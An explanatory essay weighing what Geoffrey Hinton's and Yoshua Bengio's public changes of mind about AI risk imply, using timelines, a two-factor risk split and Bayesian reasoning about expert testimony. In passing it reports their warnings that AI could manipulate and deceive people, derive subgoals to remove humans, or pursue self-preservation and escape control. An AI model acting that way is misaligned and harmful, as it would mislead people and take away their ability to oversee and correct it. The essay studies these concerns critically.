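# Evidential weight of leading AI researchers changing their minds about risk

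## The reversals and which beliefs moved

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning means training large networks of simple computing units on examples instead of writing rules for them to follow. Nearly every well-known AI system today, including chatbots, uses it. Hinton taught for decades at the University of Toronto, worked part-time for Google from 2013 to 2023, and won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, where he founded the research institute Mila. LeCun led AI research at Meta and left in late 2025 to start his own company.

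In 2023 Hinton and Bengio each said publicly that they had been wrong to think dangerous AI was far off. *Reversal* here means any publicly stated, substantial change in a senior researcher's view of AI risk, in either direction. Hinton's and Bengio's are the best known, partly because they helped invent the technology they were warning about. LeCun's view has not changed. Most people cannot check the technical claims themselves, so it is natural for them to treat a reversal as evidence about the risk itself. But "Hinton changed his mind about AI" could mean several things, which do not all bear on the risk in the same way.

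A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%. *Superhuman AI* is AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hinton and Bengio also talk about "general purpose", "human-level" or "smarter than us" AI, and they don't always distinguish these, so comparisons between their dates are slightly imprecise. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment. Loss of control and existential catastrophe can each happen without the other. For example, people might lose control of an AI system for a week and then regain it, or someone might use a perfectly obedient AI to design a virus that kills everyone.

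### Hinton from 2015 to 2026

Years before his reversal, Hinton doubted that people could control machines smarter than themselves. In November 2015 *The New Yorker* published Raffi Khatchadourian's "The Doomsday Invention", a profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that a machine much smarter than people might wipe them out. Hinton told Khatchadourian that he expected nothing of the kind before 2070. He also said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, and that political systems would use such a machine to terrorise people. He said he continued the research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

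In a March 2023 CBS interview with Brook Silva-Braga, partly transcribed in the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, Hinton said that "until quite recently" he had expected general purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. He would not completely rule out five years, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way" to that. Silva-Braga then asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton did laugh, put the chance somewhere between naught and 100 percent, and settled on "not inconceivable". He volunteered a political worry, that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous lethal weapons as soon as he had them. The post's author concluded that Hinton seemed more afraid of bad actors than of well-meaning developers losing control, and rated the interview as weak evidence of what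 he believed. That rating seems right, because Silva-Braga had invited him to dodge the question.

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*. He told Cade Metz of *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer thought so. On Twitter he gave a new range of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". That month he also described a danger from the machines themselves. MIT Sloan quoted him as saying that AI systems much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating them, so even a system that could not pull a lever itself could get a person to pull it. He found it "quite conceivable" that humanity is a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence.

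Then came numbers. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4 that he put the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. In a CBS interview the next year, which Fortune reported, he gave the same range for the chance that "these things will take over", called it a "wild guess", and compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub. All he thought the experts could agree on was that the chance was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. In December 2025, according to Storyboard18, he told CNN that he had become more worried, because AI had progressed faster than he expected and had got better at reasoning and at deceiving people. His figure was still 10 to 20%. (His own unadjusted estimate is higher, above 50%, and the public range allows for the people who disagree with him.)

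On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, with a public warning that AI might kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

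The next day the BBC programme *Newsnight* put that estimate to Hinton. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he answered, as quoted in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026), and he added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted the same answer with slightly different word order. The News International also reported that Hinton had endorsed a probability of *over* 10%, which goes further than the words it quoted. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on Business Insider, reported that Hinton thought it would be foolish to say the chance was only 1%. It also reported that he said his own timeline was first 30 to 50 years, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

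Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September. Ten days later Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported his account of how a catastrophe might happen without any bad actor. He said a system that cares only about reaching its goal may "derive subgoals" that lead it to want people out of the way. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that the 10 to 20% figure was "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, relayed Hinton's reply from an interview that *The Guardian* ran on 13 October. Hinton said that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He also thought that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt. In November he told Channel 4 News that an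 AI "Chernobyl" was coming, according to Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

One of Hinton's statements does not fit the others. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an interview published in *El País* on 21 October, quoted him as saying that he was not a "doomer" and saw a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". Six weeks earlier he had called that number foolish. He may have been answering a narrower question. He may also have meant 1% as a minimum, as he had before, and the headline left out "more than", or there may have been a translation error. These explanations are guesses, but one headline, published eight days after his remark about the bus, is weak evidence that his credence fell tenfold.

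The figures are also harder to compare than they look, because Hinton has attached them to different events and different deadlines.

| Date and outlet | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | human extinction | 30 years |
| 2025, CBS (Fortune) | 10–20% | AI systems take over | none |
| December 2025, CNN (Storyboard18) | 10–20% | AI takes over the world | none |
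| September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* (The News International) | 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| October 2026, *El País* (Alpañés) | 1% | AI "will destroy us" | none |

A takeover is a broader event than extinction, and thirty years is a longer window than ten, so a careful forecaster would rarely give nearly the same number in all of the first four rows, or keep the number unchanged while becoming more worried, as Hinton did in 2025. He has said that these numbers are guesses. They are precise enough to distinguish a serious possibility from something negligible or nearly certain, but not for much finer distinctions.

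### Bengio before and after 2023

Bengio gave a clearer account of his change. Before 2023 he expected AI to take decades to centuries to reach or exceed human level. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. That July he testified to a US Senate subcommittee.

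His new 90% interval leaves 10% for all other dates. If he split that evenly between earlier and later dates, he thought there was about a 5% chance of such AI before 2028 and a 95% chance of it by 2043. His earlier estimate of "decades to centuries" is too vague to convert in the same way, but someone who holds that view might reasonably see a 25% chance of superhuman AI by 2043. On those assumptions, his credence in it nearly quadrupled within a few months.

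In July 2023 he also told the Australian broadcaster ABC how he had arrived at a chance of catastrophe of around 20%. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. These multiply to at least 25%, so he must have applied a further discount or rounded down.

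Since then Bengio has turned much of his research towards the problem. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design AI systems without goals of their own. In January 2026 he said in an interview that he had grown much more optimistic, because he thought this work pointed towards a technical solution. But he has continued to warn that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could cause human extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). Constantin reported that in October 2026 Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international organisation that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a record of the times containment failed.

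### Splitting the risk into two factors

Bengio's arithmetic for the ABC is an instance of a general method. The probability that people lose control of superhuman AI by some date is the product of two others:

P(loss of control by the date) = P(superhuman AI by the date) × P(loss of control by the date, given such AI)

A researcher's estimate of the risk depends on when they expect superhuman AI and how likely they think things are to go wrong once it exists. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 10% in superhuman AI by 2045, and of 20% in loss of control if it arrives by then. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. If impressive new models raise the first credence to 60% and leave the second unchanged, the total becomes 0.60 × 0.20, or 12%. The researcher's estimate of the risk has risen sixfold, and they may well feel they have changed their mind about it and say so in interviews. But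 their view of whether people could control such machines has not changed. An outsider who already expected superhuman AI by 2045 would learn nothing about danger from this reversal.

Expecting superhuman AI sooner raises a person's estimate of the risk by 2045, but does almost nothing to an estimate with no deadline. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is two centuries away may still be almost sure that it will come, so learning that it will come in ten years hardly changes their view of whether AI will *ever* escape human control. Half of the figures in newspaper headlines have no date, which makes it hard to tell what has changed when they change.

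The factors also affect one another. If superhuman AI comes sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control it and governments have less time to agree on rules, so the second factor should rise too. In the example, raising it from 20% to 30% would bring the total to 18%. The extra six points reflect a belief about danger, but one that follows from the new date without any new insight into the machines. The split also omits catastrophes that people cause with AI they still control, which were much of what Hinton talked about in March 2023. Estimating existential risk from loss of control also requires a third factor, the chance that the loss is permanent or fatal.

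### Which beliefs moved

For both men the clearest change is in timing. Hinton's estimate went from "not before 2070" in 2015 to 20 years or less in March 2023 and perhaps ten or less in September 2026. The size of the change depends on which earlier estimate is used. In 2015 he allowed at least 55 years, but in 2023 he remembered his earlier view as 20 to 50 years in one interview and 30 to 50 in another. Only the 2015 figure dates from before he changed his mind, and it makes the reversal larger than his recollections do. He may have shortened his estimate gradually between 2015 and 2023.

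The later shortening is smaller than it sounds. A range of 5 to 20 years, counted from May 2023, runs from 2028 to 2043. "Ten years or less", counted from September 2026, ends in 2036. So he has moved the latest date about seven years earlier, and most of the remaining difference is time that has passed since his first estimate.

Hinton's estimates of extinction risk also fit this picture. In December 2024 he gave 10 to 20% over thirty years. If he thought superhuman AI was nearly certain within that time, the implied chance of extinction given such AI is also 10 to 20%. On *Newsnight* in September 2026 he accepted 10% over ten years. If he gave superhuman AI a 50 to 100% chance of arriving in that window, the implied chance is again 10 to 20%. The *Newsnight* answer sounded like a new alarm, but a change in expected timing could explain the whole difference without any greater pessimism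 about control. This is only a consistency check on rough numbers, and on *Newsnight* Hinton was responding to a figure that someone else had proposed.

The second kind of belief is about what digital systems can do. Hinton did change his mind about this in 2023, on technical grounds. He came to think that digital networks may be better at learning than brains are, because many copies of one model can share what each of them learns. This belief affects both factors. It brings the date forward, since the machines have less far to go than he had supposed, and it widens the gap between them and people once they arrive, which should make control harder. His remark to CNN that AI had become better at deceiving people also belongs here, and it bears more directly on control, because people cannot easily correct a system that misleads them about what it is doing. Bengio's public account describes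 less change of this kind. He was surprised by how well the new systems handled language, and he mostly responded by revising his timeline.

Hinton's 2015 remark about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones is the core of the argument he still makes about danger. He already believed it when he thought superhuman AI was more than half a century away. How prominent he makes it has changed a lot. In March 2023 he talked mostly about Putin, by May about machines that manipulate people, and in September 2026 about subgoals. If anything, he has found one exception to his old rule. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, because a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

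Bengio's second factor is harder to follow because he published no estimate of it before 2023. The only number is the one he gave the ABC, more than 50%, which combines misuse by people with loss of control. His optimism of January 2026 is clearly about the second factor, where he became less worried while his dates stayed short. A listener who tracks only the total would miss that the two halves of his view were going in opposite directions.

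The reversals of 2023 were mostly about when superhuman AI would arrive, partly about how capable AI systems were, and only slightly about whether superhuman AI would be dangerous. A critic could object that this split is too neat, since someone deciding what to do with their life would treat a danger ten years away differently from one fifty years away. In 2015, for example, Hinton already believed that superhuman AI would be dangerous, yet he went on with his research. The objection explains why the reversals were so dramatic for the two men, but it gives an outsider no extra reason to think that control will fail.

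### What could have moved them

A researcher's public position can change for several reasons. They may meet a *new argument*, or work one out, as Hinton did with his comparison of digital networks and brains. They may have *first-hand experience* of a new model that does what they thought was decades away. The dates fit this well in both cases, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. *Social pressure* can also move people towards worry when respected colleagues sign letters, or away from it when an employer or a field treats such worries as embarrassing.

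The remaining candidate explanation is *freedom to speak*, which, unlike the others, requires no change of belief. A person may have had the same credence for years and only now be able to say so. Hinton's case could be read this way, given what he said in 2015 and his stated reason for leaving Google. But he told CBS about his shorter timeline in March 2023, while still a Google employee, so his departure cannot explain that part of the change. It might explain why he was much blunter about the danger in May than he had been five weeks earlier. Freedom to speak explains less in the case of Bengio, a university professor with no comparable job to leave.

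## How a change of mind can be evidence

To learn about AI risk from Hinton's change of mind, an outsider needs to know how much more probable that change was if the danger is real than if it isn't. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to revise how probable the outsider thinks the danger is.

### What an expert's move measures

The rule is simplest with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Then:

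new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 should leave a person's credence unchanged, and a ratio below 1 should lower it.

Suppose an expert's credence in some claim about AI risk rises from 2% to 10%. The odds rise from 2/98 to 10/90, a factor of about 5.4. The expert has reacted as though the new evidence were about 5.4 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A move from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds by only 2.25, though it is larger in percentage points.

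The 5.4 measures the expert's reaction. It also measures the strength of the new evidence only if the expert updated correctly, which means starting from a sensible credence and giving each piece of evidence the right weight as it arrived. Bengio's revision in 2023 shows why this matters. If his credence in superhuman AI by 2043 went from a guessed 25% to 95%, his odds multiplied by 57. ChatGPT alone would justify that only if it were 57 times more probable in a world where superhuman AI arrives by 2043 than in one where it doesn't, which seems unlikely. Part of the jump was probably overdue, since OpenAI had published GPT-3, an earlier model in the same line, in 2020. He may also have overreacted, and the two credences alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

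### What the listener can infer

Listeners rarely see all the evidence the expert saw. They mostly see that the expert became alarmed, so they need the likelihood ratio of that change, which is the probability that this expert would become alarmed if the risk is high, divided by the probability that they would if it is low.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the evidence an expert sees over a few years has a 30% chance of alarming them if the risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low. (Evidence can alarm people when the risk is low, for example if an impressive demonstration leads nowhere.) Learning that the expert became alarmed then triples the odds that the risk is high. A listener who starts with a 5% credence that the risk is high, or odds of 1 to 19, moves to odds of 3 to 19, or 13.6%.

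Experts also become alarmed for reasons unrelated to the actual risk, such as friends signing a letter or a falling-out with an employer. Suppose evidence alone would alarm an expert with probability 30% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low, and these other causes would independently do so with probability 15% in either case. The total probability of alarm is then 1 − (0.70 × 0.85) = 40.5% if the risk is high and 1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5% if it is low. The other causes reduce the ratio of the high-risk to the low-risk probability from 3 to 1.72.

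| Chance of alarm from unrelated causes | Alarm if risk is high | Alarm if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Listener who starts at 5% ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 3.00 | 13.6% |
| 15% | 40.5% | 23.5% | 1.72 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 65% | 55% | 1.18 | 5.9% |

The first 15 points weaken the evidence most. Because of them, more than half of the alarms in the low-risk world (13.5 out of every 23.5) happen without any alarming evidence. Even if the evidence always alarmed the expert when the risk is high and never did when it is low, these points would keep the ratio from exceeding 1/0.15, or 6.7, and the listener would end at 26%. So a listener gains more from learning why an expert changed their mind than from learning their exact new estimate.

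An expert staying calm is also evidence. In the example, the probability of staying calm is 70% if the risk is high and 90% if it is low, a ratio of 0.78, which lowers the listener's probability of high risk from 5% to 3.9%. The 15% chance of an unrelated alarm does not change this ratio, because it reduces both probabilities by the same proportion. LeCun has seen much the same public models as Hinton and Bengio and has not become alarmed, so on these assumptions his calm should count in full. It counts for less if loyalty to an employer or a long-held position would have kept him calm anyway. The small drop in worry when an expert stays calm is more likely than the larger rise when one becomes alarmed, and the two balance, so a listener should not expect following experts to make them more worried on average.

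The same arithmetic applies when researchers become less worried. Bengio's optimism of January 2026 rests on his own research at LawZero. People tend to be hopeful about their own projects whether or not the projects work, so a fair amount of his hope may be unrelated to whether the research will succeed.

The likelihood ratio also applies to only one claim at a time. The evidence that alarmed Hinton and Bengio in 2023 was mostly about when superhuman AI will come. Their alarm might deserve a ratio of 3 for "superhuman AI will come soon" and something close to 1 for "people will lose control of it". A listener who applies the 3 to both will become more confident in the second claim than their alarm justifies.

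### Experts who know more and experts who judge better

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert in a debate about how people's degrees of belief should follow objective chances. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall 2004) is part of that debate. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) explains the distinction with two examples. An eyewitness to a crime is a *database-expert*, whose word is valuable because they have more information than others. A good advice columnist is an *analyst-expert*, who knows less about readers' mothers-in-law than the readers do but is better at weighing what they report.

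The two call for different rules. Write C for the listener's credences, G for the expert's, A for the claim and E for everything the listener knows. Then:

- for a database-expert, C(A | G(A) = x) = x
- for an analyst-expert, C(A | G(A | E) = x) = x

Under the database rule, the listener adopts the expert's credence. This fails when the listener knows something relevant that the expert does not. Under the analyst rule, the listener adopts the credence the expert would have if they knew what the listener knows. This is hard to apply because interviewers rarely ask experts what they would think given someone else's evidence.

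When a database-expert changes their mind, they have learned something new. Their earlier view need not have been a mistake, and a listener without that information should usually move toward the new view too. An analyst-expert can change their mind without learning any new facts, by finding a better way to weigh the old ones. That suggests the evidence was more alarming all along than people thought. But it also means that an expert valued for weighing evidence well had weighed it badly for years, which is a reason to trust the new weighing a little less.

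Hinton's change of mind plausibly reflected both private information and new analysis. He could have seen unreleased models at Google, but his stated reasons were mostly analysis. In 2022 he published the "forward-forward" algorithm, a way of training networks that he hoped was closer to how brains learn. He later said he became concerned about superintelligence while working on it, when he realised that no brain-inspired method would match backpropagation, the standard training method. Backpropagation works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Outsiders lacked the results of his experiments, but anyone in the field could have compared brain-inspired methods with backpropagation.

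Bengio's reversal more clearly reflected an analyst's judgment than special access, because anyone could use ChatGPT. But members of the public could not easily judge whether its fluency was a clever trick or an advance researchers had thought was decades away. Bengio knew how hard the problem had looked, and the public could learn that from his surprise.

Briggs adds that a listener choosing between supposed experts should first judge their credentials on the evidence already in hand, and only then use their predictions to revise other beliefs. People often reverse this order with the Turing winners. Those who already fear AI decide that LeCun does not understand it, and those who don't fear it decide that Hinton is past his best.

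Experts may also doubt their own expertise, as Hinton does when he calls his numbers guesses. *Deference done better* shows that the standard rules for deferring to experts fail in such cases, and proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to base any decision on their opinions rather than one's own. By that test, a person might well use Hinton's credences to decide how soon to prepare for much better models, but their own to decide what governments should do.

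### When the argument replaces the expert

Hinton and Bengio have both explained their reasons at length, and a listener who understands those reasons needs to rely less on the experts. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time when it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that, so the sprinkler is said to *screen off* the night.

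Experts and arguments form a similar chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because they meet those arguments. A listener who hears only the belief can infer that there are probably good arguments somewhere. A listener who has the arguments has the middle of the chain already, and then:

P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument)

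Listeners count the same evidence twice if they update on it themselves and then update again on hearing that it changed a researcher's mind. Suppose a listener who puts the risk at 5% tries ChatGPT and correctly multiplies their odds by 3, reaching 13.6%. They then hear that ChatGPT alarmed Bengio too. If they multiply by 3 again, they reach 32%, although they have only one piece of evidence.

In practice the screening is never complete, for two reasons Yudkowsky gave. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may depend on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. The economist Robin Hanson replied that people rarely present full technical cases to audiences able to follow them, and that the arguments they do present are often a small part of what convinced them. A much later commenter worried about the opposite mistake, in which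 audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments and popular cranks do well in debates as a result.

Gallow raises a stronger objection in *Local and Global Deference*, arguing that an expert who deserves deference should still deserve it after the listener learns what the expert's evidence is. Hall's distinction mostly resolves the apparent contradiction with screening off. Once a listener has all of a database-expert's data and weighs it equally well, deferring and thinking for oneself give the same answer, so the expert adds nothing. An analyst-expert can still add a lot, because the listener may have every fact and not know what to make of them.

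How much weight Hinton's opinion should still carry depends on the topic. His sense of what large networks will learn to do next, which bears on how capable AI will be and when, comes from decades of building them, and he can't put all of it into an interview. But his argument that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones is short enough for anyone to examine, and he has no special practice in controlling things smarter than himself, since nobody has. A listener who has thought about that argument should give little further weight to the fact that Hinton believes it.

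### Whether the path matters

Suppose two experts both now put the risk at 15%. One has been at 15% for a decade, and the other was at 1% until last year. The second expert's view may seem to deserve more weight, because something must have been powerful enough to multiply their odds by about 17.5.

Whether this matters depends on why the convert started at 1%. Perhaps the listener and both experts would all have said 5% before looking at any evidence, and the convert's early evidence happened to point towards safety. That evidence multiplied the convert's odds by 0.19, and the later evidence multiplied them by 17.5. The combined factor is about 3.4, which takes an estimate from 5% to 15%. The steady expert's evidence has the same combined factor, so in this case both experts deserve equal weight, even though they reached 15% by different paths.

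Now suppose instead that the convert started at 1% only by temperament, because the idea seemed absurd. Then the whole factor of 17.5 comes from evidence that the listener may lack, and a listener at 5% who trusted it fully would go to 48%. This can even reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a listener at 20% learns that an expert has gone from 2% to 10%. Averaging the two opinions would lower the listener's estimate to 15%. But if the expert's 2% was only temperament, the expert has found evidence for the claim, and the listener should multiply their odds by 5.4, which raises their estimate to 58%.

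Some formal rules for updating on an expert's credence ignore what the expert believed before. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) analyses a rule in which the listener multiplies their own odds by the expert's odds, and *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) discusses when this amounts to adding the expert's evidence to the listener's own. Under this rule, a listener at 5% who hears "15%" would drop to 0.9%, because any credence under 50% counts as evidence against the claim. That would be right if the expert had started at even odds, but it is wrong if the expert rose to 15% from 1%.

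Real starting points are a mixture of evidence and temperament, so the convert deserves some extra weight, though much less than the full 17.5. A second argument for extra weight is that converts had to overcome resistance. Suppose evidence would alarm a sceptic with probability 6% if the risk is high and 1% if it is low, and a more excitable colleague with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The sceptic's alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 6, and the colleague's only 1.5. But evidence alarms the sceptic so rarely that alarms from unrelated causes can easily outnumber those from evidence. If both people also have a 15% chance of alarm from such causes, the sceptic's ratio falls to 1.27, slightly below the colleague's 1.35. If that chance is 2%, the sceptic's ratio is 2.6 and the colleague's is 1.5. Resistance therefore makes a conversion more informative only if the person also resists bad reasons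 for converting, so someone who rejected every argument for twenty years and then gave way when their friends did is poor evidence.

A convert's admitted error also counts against them. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) used a large set of real human probability judgements to simulate communities in which each agent gradually gives more weight to peers who outperform it. The agents learned whom to defer to without anyone labelling the experts in advance. By that standard, someone who now admits having been badly wrong about the pace of AI should lose influence to those who were right. That is a fair point against Hinton and Bengio on timing, but it does not apply in the same way to the danger, because events have not yet shown whether 1% or 15% was the better estimate.

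An expert whose view has stayed the same may not have a better record than one who changed their mind. Yudkowsky has warned of the danger for far longer than Hinton, but *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a forum post, argues that it was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast take-off, a sudden jump from modest AI to vastly superhuman AI. The arguments had significant gaps, and some people moved towards slower scenarios after others published the counterarguments. A person can worry early for reasons that do not hold up, and that worry should not count as foresight.

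Listeners seem to respond to conversions, though perhaps not for good reasons. A convert risks stigma and may lose money or allies, so economists and psychologists would expect the admission to make the speaker more believable. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, tested this on 727 US adults with video excerpts from a talk by Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who went from opposing genetically modified crops to championing them. One group saw Lynas argue for the crops, a second heard that he had changed his mind, and a third heard him explain why. The conversion messages changed attitudes more than the plain argument did, but they did so by making the argument seem stronger, not by making viewers trust Lynas more. The University of Exeter's *Controversial science critics who turn into believers can sway others, research shows* reports that explaining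 the conversion had no more effect than announcing it. This was one speaker on one topic, but it suggests that people give a conversion extra weight without much regard to its cause, which is what should determine the weight.

Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind should count as some evidence about timing. Both spent their careers on AI and had strong reasons to prefer a comfortable view of it, and nearly everyone else also misjudged how fast it would progress. Hinton's change of mind adds almost no evidence about control, because he already held his current view on that in 2015 and had no resistance to overcome.

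### The argument over Hinton's authority

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* (Bowman 2023) asked whether a friend of Bowman's, who had doubted the case for AI risk until Hinton spoke out in May 2023, was right to change his mind so much on the word of one expert. Bowman argued that the pioneers each have 30 to 40 years of knowledge, but so do other specialists, and the people who build current models know more about them. He credited the pioneers with backing neural networks when most of the field preferred hand-written symbolic rules, and with continuing to work on them while they were out of favor from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. But he thought they had done so partly for the wrong reason, that the networks resembled brains, and he noted that they, like nearly everyone, had failed to foresee the recent acceleration. He concluded that the pioneers deserve more weight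 than most other sources, but that any one expert deserves less weight on AI risk than on most subjects, because nobody has real expertise in forecasting it.

A commenter objected to the point about brains, arguing that the pioneers imitated the brain because of what it can do and ended up with very capable networks, which does not look like luck. That seems right, and Hinton's reversal strengthens the objection. He gave up the assumption that the brain's way of learning is better, which Bowman thought had misled him. It would be odd to hold the old bias against him without crediting him for dropping it.

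Bowman's conclusion about the friend holds up better. To go from 5% to 50% on one reversal, a listener needs a likelihood ratio of 19. The ratio can't be that high if the unrelated causes alone would alarm the expert more than about 5% of the time. Few people could rule that out for a famous scientist they know from television. Bowman's standard also treats the two camps alike. It discounts AI researchers from outside deep learning, including both Judea Pearl, who worries about the risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who does not.

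Shortly after Hinton's Nobel Prize in October 2024, someone asked on the same forum, *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk). The questioner had changed their own view very little because of either Hinton or LeCun, and suspected that people cited Hinton only to impress the public and elites. Several commenters agreed. One called him the "ultimate appeal-to-authority" and admitted this was not a very rational argument, but thought dismissing an idea because of its low status was even less rational. Another guessed that Hinton might have seen private models at Google.

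The most interesting reply held that Hinton's concern is evidence that worrying about AI "isn't silly", more than evidence that the worry is correct. He has deep technical knowledge, seems sane, is very clever and has no obvious stake in frightening people, so anyone who laughs at the worry has to laugh at him too. (The commenter noted that he probably owns Google shares, but did not think this explained much.)

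The distinction between showing that a worry isn't silly and showing that it is correct is a good one, but evidence for the first can also be evidence for the second. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the worry is nonsense and the risk is zero, and a 40% chance that the problem is serious and the risk is 12.5%. The listener's overall estimate of the risk is then 0.40 × 12.5%, or 5%. Suppose also that Hinton would be worried with probability 50% if the problem is serious and 5% if it is nonsense. After hearing that he is worried, the listener should be about 87% sure that the problem is serious, and their estimate of the risk should more than double, to 10.9%.

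The same testimony leaves a listener who already took the problem seriously at 12.5%, where they were before Hinton spoke. In this example, no number of worried laureates could raise anyone's estimate above 12.5%, because their worry is evidence that the problem is serious, but not of how a serious problem will turn out. Raising it further would take evidence about the AI systems themselves or about people's ability to control them. So the questioner, who already knew the arguments, could reasonably be unmoved by a statement that reasonably moved many other people.

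## New technical arguments as a cause

Hinton has given nearly the same explanation for his reversal many times. In an interview quoted on a page of personal notes titled *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he had changed his mind about the dangers because of his research at Google. He had been trying to design language models that would run on low-power analog hardware, and the work showed him how much AI systems gain from being digital. At a panel that MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines recorded in October 2023 (CBMM, 2023), he called this an "epiphany" and dated it to that spring. For fifty years he had thought that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work better, and he no longer believed it.

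### Mortal and immortal computers

Digital computers separate software from hardware. Engineers make the components so uniform that the same program or trained network gives the same results on any machine, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of electricity. Hinton calls such systems *immortal* because if one machine breaks, its owner can load the program or network onto another.

An analog computer could run a neural network on much less power by using physical quantities such as voltages to do the arithmetic, instead of representing every number in binary. But analog chips differ slightly from one another, so a network that learned to exploit the quirks of one chip would be useless on another, and its knowledge would be lost when the chip failed. Hinton calls this *mortal* computation in the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, and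 brains are an example of it. Another machine could acquire the knowledge only by learning to imitate the first one's outputs, a form of education that Hinton describes as slow and painful.

*Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (Philippakis and Wiltschko, 2022), an interview from April 2022, shows Hinton already making this distinction a year before his alarm. He wanted a toaster that could discuss toast with its owner, running on a two-dollar chip that used a few watts. He expected people to grow such chips instead of manufacturing them, each one slightly different, like the roots of plants raised in identical pots. The tradeoff for making them cheaply was that each chip's knowledge would die with it. He was hopeful about this prospect and did not treat the immortal machines as a threat.

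### How copies pool what they learn

Each connection between the units of a neural network has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights hold everything the network has learned. During training the network predicts, for example, the next word of a text, and backpropagation then computes a small correction to every weight at once.

Take three copies of one network and follow a single weight that stands at 0.50 in all of them. The copy reading French novels would do better with 0.53, the copy reading computer code with 0.49, and the copy reading medical papers with 0.51. The average of those changes is +0.01, so the program sets the weight to 0.51 in every copy, and does the same for all the other weights. The copies are now identical again, each has absorbed a little French, code and medicine, and they can go on to the next batch. With K copies the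 rule is:

new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here w is the list of weights, g₁ is the first copy's *gradient* (how fast its error would grow as each weight rises), and η is a small number that sets the step size.

Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who automatically know whatever any one of them learns (BBC interview, quoted in Fortune, 2023). The comparison is a bit generous, because with equal-sized batches the averaged step is exactly the one a single network would take after processing all the batches itself. Ten thousand copies therefore learn no more from each page than one copy would, but they process ten thousand times as many pages in the same time.

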